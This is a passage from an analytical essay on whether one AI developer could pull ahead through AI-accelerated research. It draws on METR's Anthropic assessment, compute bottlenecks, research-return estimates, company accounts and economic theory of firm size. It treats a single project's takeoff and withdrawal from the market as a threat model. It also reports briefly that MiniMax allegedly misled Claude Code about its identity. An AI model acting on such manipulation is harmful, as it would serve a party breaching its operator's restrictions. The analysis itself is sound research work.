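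Buckmaster found the choice of method suspicious. Hardly anyone else was trying to solve the problem by adding a force, and Buckmaster doubted that a model given only the problem statement would settle on that approach within days. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer, but said this was not an accusation.

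OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It had assigned different groups of agents to every official version of the problem, with and without a force, and its proof differed significantly from theirs. At first it said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. That period includes mid-August, when the pair made their main breakthrough, but not the earlier months of a project that had lasted most of a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* suggests that the agents' logs and the data terms of the products the pair used could settle the matter.

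Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, a false rumour that the pair had solved the Navier–Stokes problem was enough to start the effort. The pair had actually solved the Euler problem. The general strategy was already public, and Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. With published ideas, a strong model and a reason to try, OpenAI needed four days. Developers may find it harder to follow each other's AI research this quickly, because a computer can check a proof easily, but testing a new training method may require a large, expensive experiment.

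If Buckmaster's suspicion were correct, the case would be more worrying for followers than for leaders, because a company would have learned from what its customers typed. In distillation, knowledge passes the other way, from a company to its customers. The developer with the most users would see the most unpublished ideas from others, and could collect them while keeping its own secret.

### Tighter secrecy

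The leading companies publish much less than they did in 2017. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it, citing competition as well as safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. Patel chose guests from "openish" companies, where researchers can speak on the record, for a long discussion of how AI research now works.

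In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had given METR unusual access, including to data on training runs, internal test scores and compute. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks.

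So Anthropic believes its rivals would benefit from learning some of what it knows, though it may not know whether they have already learned it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions also make a local takeoff harder to detect, because a leading developer has the most reason to withhold the figures that would reveal one.

Restricting access to a model delays copying less than one might expect. Less than six months after giving Mythos Preview to its first partners, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, Ruberry reported. The measured gaps between developers also haven't clearly grown as secrecy has tightened, though the strictest measures are recent.

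### If AI systems replaced the researchers

Kokotajlo argues that spying would become harder once AI systems did the research. The same argument applies to hiring a rival's staff, though managers and outside assessors, such as METR's, would still know some of the secrets.

How much this would slow copying depends on how much of it now goes through people, which nobody has measured. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, the lead settles at six months when diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. If, hypothetically, products account for five of those ten percentage points, staff for three and publications for two, then diffusion would fall to 7% a month once staff stopped carrying secrets, and the lead would settle at 8.6 months. If the leader also stopped publishing, the lead would settle at a year. But if staff now account for seven points, losing that channel alone would raise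 the lead to 20 months.

Davidson thinks spies and hackers account for only a small part of diffusion, and that selling and publicising o1 probably mattered more. R1 fits this view, since DeepSeek caught up quickly without any known theft of OpenAI's weights or code. The case offers little evidence about knowledge that spreads through staff, which moves mostly among American companies and may be the main reason they stay so evenly matched.

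Davidson also replied that followers could use AI to copy the leader. Kokotajlo accepted this only if the followers' AI was about as good as the leader's. The Navier–Stokes episode is an extreme example of how fast AI systems can act on a hint, but OpenAI had one of the strongest models in existence, so it was not a follower.

Followers with weaker AI can partly compensate by renting the leader's AI. NSA, CISA and FBI allege that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write and refine its internal software, and tried to mislead it into treating itself as a MiniMax product. A company that sells AI able to do AI research is selling its competitors the labour they need to catch up. It could refuse to serve known competitors, but the Chinese developers were already getting access through intermediaries, in violation of Anthropic's regional restrictions.

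## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Leading AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, so one of them could already be getting further ahead of the rest. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied the company's internal data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the data covered unreleased models, but that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

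Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the old pace or as high as 3 times.

### How METR got to a factor of two

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

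The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR analysed the data in other ways, such as by changing its assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

A single big improvement can also look like faster progress, but it adds to a company's lead only once, whereas a faster rate keeps adding to it. Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a jump when it introduced Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. That is hard to defend because the scores of unreleased models continued to rise quickly. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's graph also fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

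METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. In that case, AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

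Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic had reached a similar estimate on its own. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but METR and Anthropic used the same company's data.

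### Whether Anthropic is gaining on its rivals

When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This doesn't necessarily mean that 1.4 is the whole industry's acceleration and that Anthropic's advantage is growing, because METR's two explanations for the drop are both about measurement. One is that the 1.9 estimate relies on scores that understate Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look too fast. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other developers do, in which case comparing them with other developers' models would understate Anthropic's progress.

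Even if the tempting interpretation were right, the effect on Anthropic's lead would be modest. Suppose Anthropic advances at 1.9 times the old pace and its nearest rival at 1.4 times. Each year, Anthropic would gain half a year of progress at the old pace, or a little over three months at its new pace. A rival that hadn't accelerated would fall nearly six months further behind each year. OpenAI didn't fall behind like that, since it drew level with Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, though Anthropic may have used part of its gain to catch up first.

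The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, makes a strong case that Anthropic was catching up. OpenAI's rate of progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate didn't change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. If both companies got the same one-off benefit from training models to reason, and Anthropic got it later, then Anthropic's recent acceleration came partly from adopting a method OpenAI had already used. The timing also fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that judgement relies on evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see.

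*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from the spring of 2026, estimated that AI was making research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. If every leading company speeds up equally, none of them gains any lead in time over the others.

### How much research AI does by itself

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, which makes it less reliable than a simple count, such as lines of code. AI's role is much larger by that measure, since it was already writing over 80% of the company's approved code in May.

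The speed-up from AI depends on more than the share of the work it does. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any human time, and the staff spread themselves over the other 74%, the company would get about 35% more done. The gain could be larger if AI also helped people with the work they still lead, or smaller if supervising it took a lot of time. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

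The most impressive figures describe individual productivity. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Anthropic also reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though its *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still argued that the increase implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple model where coding accounts for a third of research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8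 is 2. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how large individual gains are compatible with METR's much smaller figure for overall progress. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

Better models come from more training compute and better software. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Better software comes from researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips for experiments doesn't change, tripling research output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for the necessary increase in labour is four- to ninefold at first and perhaps tenfold now, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

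### A doubling in the research test

A project with 10% of the world's research inputs produces 10% of its research if it is as productive as everyone else. If its productivity doubles and nobody else's changes, it produces 0.2 units for every 0.9 produced elsewhere, or about 18% of the total. Tripling its productivity, to match Cotra's higher figure for software progress, would raise its share to 25%. It would need to become nine times as productive to produce half of the world's research.

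These calculations favor the project because they assume that research elsewhere does not become more productive. If the rest of the world's research became 1.6 times as productive, a project that had doubled its own productivity would supply only 12% of the total.

The gains would also have to grow faster than they spread. If AI doubled a leading company's research productivity every year, the company would take a little over two years to go from two times its old productivity to nine times. By then, a rival six months behind on the same path would be more than six times as productive as it used to be.

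### Experiments need chips

A company can't make its research nine times as productive just by running more AI researchers if they all have to wait for the same chips. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it. Many AI researchers could produce thousands of ideas in an afternoon, but the company might be able to test only a few that week. The AI researchers also run on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

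How serious this is depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Researchers who think harder might choose better experiments, stop bad ones earlier, or learn more from small ones. Economists express how easily labour and compute can replace each other as an elasticity of substitution. The table gives the results for a project with 10% of the world's research labour and compute, assuming the two start out equally important, the project adds only labour, and nobody else changes.

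| Elasticity of substitution | Research output after a tenfold increase in labour | Share of world research | Labour needed to match everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 1.8 times | 17% | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 26% | 81 times |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.3 times | 32% | 25 times |

In the first row, even an infinite number of researchers would only double output. The project can eventually match everyone else by adding labour alone if the elasticity is above about 0.76. Cotra's calculation assumes an elasticity of 1 for simplicity.

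In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. With their first model, they found that the two substitute well. Their second model differed only in accounting for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. With that change, they found that additional labour achieves little without additional compute.

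Later work has not settled which model is right. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but they are unsure whether this is the case. Small experiments may be misleading about what will work at the frontier, but developers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI researchers might find better ways to do so. Tadepalli's 2026 model leaves out experiments and includes only the compute that runs AI researchers.

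OpenAI's November report contains a hint that chips are becoming the limiting factor. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that the company's researchers had increased their use of AI roughly tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 considered this a reason to doubt METR's conclusion about Anthropic, since the two companies have similarly good models and should benefit similarly. It might be, but the number of experiments doesn't measure whether they became larger or better chosen. Anthropic could also be getting more out of its AI than OpenAI does, which would be much more favorable to a single project's chances of pulling ahead.

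*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic withheld the details, so outsiders can't tell how METR weighed the shortage of chips for experiments.

### Methods that pay off at large scale

Experiments might have to be large because some methods are much better only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed the most important innovations from small models and measured the loss, they could account for less than a tenfold improvement.

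Most of the missing progress seems to come from the transformer. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. By extrapolating to the scale of frontier models and adding estimates from other research, they could account for nearly 7,000-fold of the total progress. Most of the other innovations they tested gave about the same benefit at every scale.

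This favours large projects, because a small developer that copies a leader's method may get much less out of it. If a method's benefit doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, a developer that trains with a thousand times as much compute gets eight times the benefit. The meek-models calculation, which several of the same researchers worked on, assumes the small developer gets the full benefit of every algorithmic improvement, so it may underestimate how long the small developer takes to catch up.

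The other advantage is in testing. The research test assumes that the rest of the world can pool its chips, but they belong to thousands of separate owners. A university with a hundred chips can't get part of the answer by running a small part of a frontier-scale experiment. If the most valuable discoveries need experiments of that scale, most of the world's compute contributes little to finding them, and a project with a tenth of the world's compute could need much less than a ninefold advantage.

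However, several companies can run experiments of that size. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each use roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, so the need for scale gives them a much larger advantage over small developers than over one another. Some methods that work well at large scale also take little compute to discover. For example, Google's researchers trained the largest of their original transformers in three and a half days on eight chips. The need for large experiments would also slow a leader's AI researchers, since they couldn't make progress by running thousands of tiny tests.

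### Estimates of r

If chips for experiments don't become the limit, acceleration depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues, used historical data on three fields of AI research and got central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Values like these would bring progress to ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else got in the way.

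Progress accelerates much more slowly if *r* is slightly above 1 than if it is near 2. At a constant *r*, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 3.3 × *r*/(*r* − 1) doublings of software efficiency. That is 7 doublings if *r* is 1.9, 20 if it is 1.2, and 51 if it is 1.07. Software efficiency might reach a physical limit before doubling 51 times.

The last value is Tadepalli's central estimate for returns to efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Returns to capability, which determine how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks, are estimated to be much higher, at 3.45, though their interval also extends below 1. An explosion needs both to be above 1, which happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

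Better data on efficiency would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better data on any other part of the model, but existing estimates of efficiency's growth rate differ by a factor of ten. The scaling experiments suggest this may be partly because efficiency is improving quickly for large models and slowly for small ones, so there may not be a single rate.

None of these estimates is specific to one company, so a high *r* would speed up every developer that had automated its research.

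### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but doubts that this will cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. On a scale like Yudkowsky's *k*, where 1 is self-sustaining, that would put its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Each improvement would then lead to further improvements worth a total of 11% to 25% of the original before the effect died out.

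Naam argues that AI research is harder than the tests suggest and that each advance takes more resources than the last. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress at its present speed. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, though the article came out more than five weeks before METR's report.

METR's findings make the claim about acceleration harder to defend. They also surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. But a doubling in speed doesn't make the loop self-sustaining. A better tool makes a company's staff faster, and they speed up again only if the tool helps enough in building the next one. Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that the gains aren't yet large enough for an explosion, although they think newer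 systems are probably getting close.

Cotra argues that if progress has stayed at its new speed while ideas got harder to find, AI's contribution must have grown throughout that time. If it keeps growing, progress should speed up again. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this depends on both METR's estimate and the simple model of labour and compute being right.

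Another objection is that AI can improve itself only at tasks a computer can check. Cindy Wu, replying to an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argued that most of the work of making general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements on one such measure have often carried over to others. For example, researchers built the transformer to translate languages, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

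Patel's reply applies better to predicting text than to deciding which research direction should get a month of compute. METR's estimate has the same limitation, since it covers tasks with clear answers and METR was unsure how far the gains extend to other work.

Patel also replied to the concern that AI will run short of good data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in predicting text than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it more carefully and generating artificial text. AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so an AI that could do their job could presumably do both too. But the datasets in the study were public, so any developer could have used them.

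## Company accounts: selling AI work or keeping it in-house

Serving customers takes chips that could be used for research, so a project attempting a local takeoff might have to turn away paying work. So far the leading companies have sold more every year, and their accounts give some idea of what it would cost them to stop selling.

### When a chip is worth more in the laboratory

Suppose a project has one spare block of chips for a year. It could sell the AI's work on that block for an income of *m*, or do research with a value of *V*₀. Renting another block next year would cost *c*, and the research done on it would be worth *V*₁. The project should keep the spare block for research only if

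*V*₀ > *m* and *V*₀ > (*m*/*c*) × *V*₁.

The second condition is easy to forget. A company that sells AI work can buy chips with the income, so giving up one block of research now may allow several blocks later.

Selling a block can be the better choice even when the research it would do is worth more than customers would pay. As an invented example, suppose the research is worth $3 billion and customers would pay $2 billion. If a block costs $1 billion to rent next year, the project could use the customers' money to rent two. Those two would do $6 billion worth of research, assuming research is worth as much then as now. The project should keep the block only if waiting a year would cut the value of research by more than half, for example because a rival is about to automate its own research.

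Even a project that can't wait may do better by selling. If it can rent a block of chips at short notice for $1.6 billion, the $2 billion from selling pays for 1.25 blocks this year, so it can do more research immediately. Keeping its own block makes sense if renting one at short notice costs more than $2 billion, or if nobody has any to rent.

The value of the research is the hardest number to estimate. If a project thought a block of AI work had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an advantage worth $3 trillion, it would value the block at $3 billion, but an accountant couldn't verify that figure. The income from sales also needs adjusting, because a sale to a rival that uses the work to catch up is worth less than its price.

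### Anthropic's expensive chips

In autumn 2026 Anthropic published its accounts as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Despite this growth, the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It mainly blamed computing capacity rented on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares.

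Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). In the third quarter it needed more than it expected and took a $5 billion charge for buying the extra capacity at short notice.

That purchase is a clue to how much Anthropic values research. If customers needed the extra capacity, the company could have taken it from researchers, or the other way around. It paid the higher price instead, which suggests that it thought both uses were worth at least that much. But it may have paid because some chips were unsuitable for the other use, or because a training run was too far along to interrupt.

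Serving customers had become very profitable by the first half of 2026. In those six months, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the compute bill went on serving customers. Each dollar spent on compute for customers therefore brought in more than five dollars of revenue, though some of that revenue went to sales staff and to cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI earned much less per dollar in late 2025, when GPT-5 and the models sold alongside it brought in about $6 billion on $4 billion of compute.

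The rule depends on what the next block would earn, which the accounts don't show. Anthropic's average return is above five to one, but that doesn't mean it should sell everything, because to sell more, a company has to find less eager customers or lower its prices. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

Research also protects future sales. Frontier models hold their lead only briefly, so Epoch AI inferred that a company whose models stopped improving would struggle to keep its market advantage. A company could therefore spend most of its compute on research just to keep its customers, without any plan to outgrow the rest of the world.

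### Customers, training runs and experiments

The table combines Epoch AI's figures for total cloud spending with its separate estimates for research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The last row comes from Anthropic's filing. Research here includes training.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | Research | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about $5 billion (74%) | about $2 billion (26%) |
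| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $9 billion (55%) | about $7 billion (45%) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | more than half | less than a third |

OpenAI's research figure for 2025 was a projection, but it is close to the $10.6 billion in research and development spending that TechSpot reports went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main compute suppliers.

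OpenAI shifted towards serving customers between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic seems to have shifted towards in-house research. Anthropic spent more on research compute in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, but its sales grew so fast that it could also serve far more customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

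Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to serving customers or to the final training runs for its released models. Epoch AI reports that experiments also take most of the research compute at other developers. A project trying to pull ahead would want more chips for experiments.

A company can also postpone experiments when customers need the chips. In March 2025 a new image generator brought ChatGPT a million new users in an hour, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*. OpenAI borrowed compute from its research division to serve them and delayed some new features.

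### What a complete withdrawal would gain

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and customers, so it could have doubled its research compute by no longer serving customers. On Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, this would have made its research about 41% faster, far short of the six- to eightfold gain it would have needed to match everyone else. Anthropic would gain less from the same move because its customers use a smaller share of its compute.

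If OpenAI stopped selling AI work, it would free up compute for its own research, but it would soon have had that much extra compute anyway. It has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and at that rate its compute doubles in less than eight months. Stopping sales would also put later growth at risk, so it makes most sense for a short period when a few months of faster research might decide who wins.

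Anthropic could afford such a sprint. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of costs at the third quarter's rate with no revenue. If costs kept rising as fast as they did from the second quarter to the third, the money would last a little under nine months, which is still longer than the leading American companies' usual lead over one another.

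Anthropic could not stop selling AI work for long without new investors. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic would still owe this money.

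Investors might be willing to pay, though. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic raised $110.8 billion, nearly seven times its revenue. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling anything. Most of Anthropic's investors presumably expect large sales, but investors who expected a takeoff could fund a project to forgo customers for longer than its own revenue would allow.

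### The case for selling

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that laboratories expect too much from automating research. They estimated that spending on research and development explains only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, with the rest coming from other things, such as more and better equipment. If productivity grows 2% a year, research contributes 0.4 percentage points. Multiplying that contribution by five would raise growth to 3.6%, a large increase but not explosive growth.

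They also argued that research requires so many different abilities that an AI able to replace researchers could replace most other workers at about the same time. AI would then earn far more across the economy than in laboratories, so a company that kept it in the laboratory would give up an enormous income. They expected AI's effects to be widespread and easy to see. Their argument supports Hanson's claim that groups that trade stay ahead of isolated ones. A month later the pair co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they had a financial interest in being right.

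Their argument about abilities looks weaker now. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, long before AI could do most jobs. AI research is done almost entirely on computers, and companies have worked especially hard to make their models good at programming. But that skill has also made the models' work more valuable to customers. Parekh attributes Anthropic's growth to its coding and office tools, so customers are paying for much the same skills that its researchers need.

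A more basic problem is that Erdil and Barnett measured value to the whole economy, whereas a project trying to outgrow everyone else needs to raise its own share. Research that adds little to world output could still put one project far ahead of its rivals. And even if most of the value comes from automating ordinary work, the project could run the businesses that do this work rather than sell its AI to them.

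### Why companies stop growing

The economist Ronald Coase explained in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies do some things themselves and buy others. Using a market has costs, because somebody has to find a supplier, negotiate a price and write a contract. A manager can avoid these costs by telling an employee what to do. But managing has costs too, and they rise as a company grows and its managers lose track of what everyone is doing. In Coase's theory, a company expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

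Anthropic's relationship with its suppliers illustrates both drawbacks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic, but they also compete with it, invest in it and buy its products. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that these suppliers could put their own needs first and learn about its strategy from what it orders. Anthropic is now setting up its own data centres to depend on them less, but outside partners will still find the land and power and manage the sites, presumably because they can do it more cheaply.

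Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI could remove most of the costs that limit a company's size. Employees have their own goals. They compete for promotion, hide bad news and do less than they promised, so the company pays other people to check on them. These problems grow faster than the workforce, because the number of pairs who might misunderstand or mistrust each other rises from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. If all the workers were copies of an AI that shared the goals of the person in charge, nearly all these problems would disappear. Dai could see no reason, on efficiency grounds, why copies of one AI shouldn't run the entire economy.

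Merging companies also avoids adding a separate mark-up at each stage of production, a benefit Dai mentioned. Suppose customers buy 100 − *P* units of a product at a price of *P*, and production costs nothing. A monopolist would charge 50, sell 50 units and make 2,500. If one monopolist makes a component and another makes the finished product, each adds its own mark-up. The first charges 50 for the component, the second charges 75 for the product, and they sell only 25 units and make 1,875 between them. If they merge, the price falls to 50, output doubles and total profit rises by a third. A project that absorbed its suppliers and customers could make gains like this at every stage, and outsiders that still bought from and sold to separate companies would find it hard to compete.

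Dai's argument is the strongest economic one for a project keeping its AI's work to itself, and it is a more direct reply to Erdil and Barnett than any argument about research. If Dai is right, a project could keep much more of that work in-house instead of selling it, even if AI research slowed down.

Coase anticipated one of the main objections to Dai's argument. He observed in a footnote that an invention such as the telephone can lower the cost of trading as well as the cost of managing a company, so it may make companies larger or smaller. AI systems could also lower the cost of trading, by finding suppliers, negotiating and checking contracts in seconds. If that cost falls as fast as the cost of managing, Dai's argument gives no reason for companies to grow.

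Copies of an AI that share the same goals would still know different things. A copy running a factory in Brazil would know things about the factory that a copy in Canada didn't. They would not lie to each other, but exchanging and using that information would still take time and compute. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes equations show that a large group of AIs can work together on one problem, though a mathematical proof is much easier to check than a decision about what a factory should make. The copies would also have to share the goals of the person in charge, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

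Even if Dai is right about the costs, one company might not end up with everything. If several companies had suitable AI, they could all expand, which could leave a few giants. Dai expected that countries might see the same opportunity, nationalise their productive resources and put one AI in charge. The project to worry about would then be run by a government.

### Signs of a retreat from the market

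An obvious sign of a takeoff would be a company using its best models internally while withholding them from sale. Companies already do this for weeks or months, but usually for unrelated reasons. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared people would misuse it. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent much of the time before releasing it in March 2023 on safety work. A government might also ask a company to wait while officials test a model or fix weaknesses in computer systems that the model could exploit.

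Cost is another explanation. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its service for developers less than five months after launch. By then it had introduced a model that did similar work far more cheaply. A company may be able to afford to run a very large model for a few hundred researchers but not for millions of customers.

How a company divides its chips between customers and its own work is better evidence that it is keeping AI work in-house than the absence of one model from sale. A company that withholds a dangerous model can use the capacity to serve customers with older ones, and a company that finds a model too expensive will want to sell cheaper ones. A project that was keeping its work in-house would move chips from customers to research, let its total sales stagnate, and turn away people willing to pay more than the chips cost. Or, as Dai's argument suggests, it might start designing drugs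 or running its own factories with models that outsiders couldn't rent. Anthropic was doing close to the opposite in the third quarter of 2026, cutting prices and buying expensive capacity while its revenue grew by 47%.

Anthropic's plans are more ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would improve AI, and reports the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company could pursue that plan and keep selling AI work to fund the research. But if the plan succeeded, each chip would become more valuable for research, which would weaken the case for selling unless customers also paid more.

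A retreat from selling AI work could also show up in company accounts too late. Anthropic published its July to September results on 2 November, so a retreat that began on 1 July would not have appeared in its accounts for four months. OpenAI, which hasn't yet sold shares to the public, doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts.

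## Outside chips, energy and factories

Even a project with unlimited money would have to wait for its suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic train their own models, but other companies make the chips they use, own most of their data centres and generate their electricity. A project might outpace the rest of the world's AI research while still depending on these companies, but to outgrow the rest of the world's economy, it would have to take over most of what they do.

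### From a design to a finished chip

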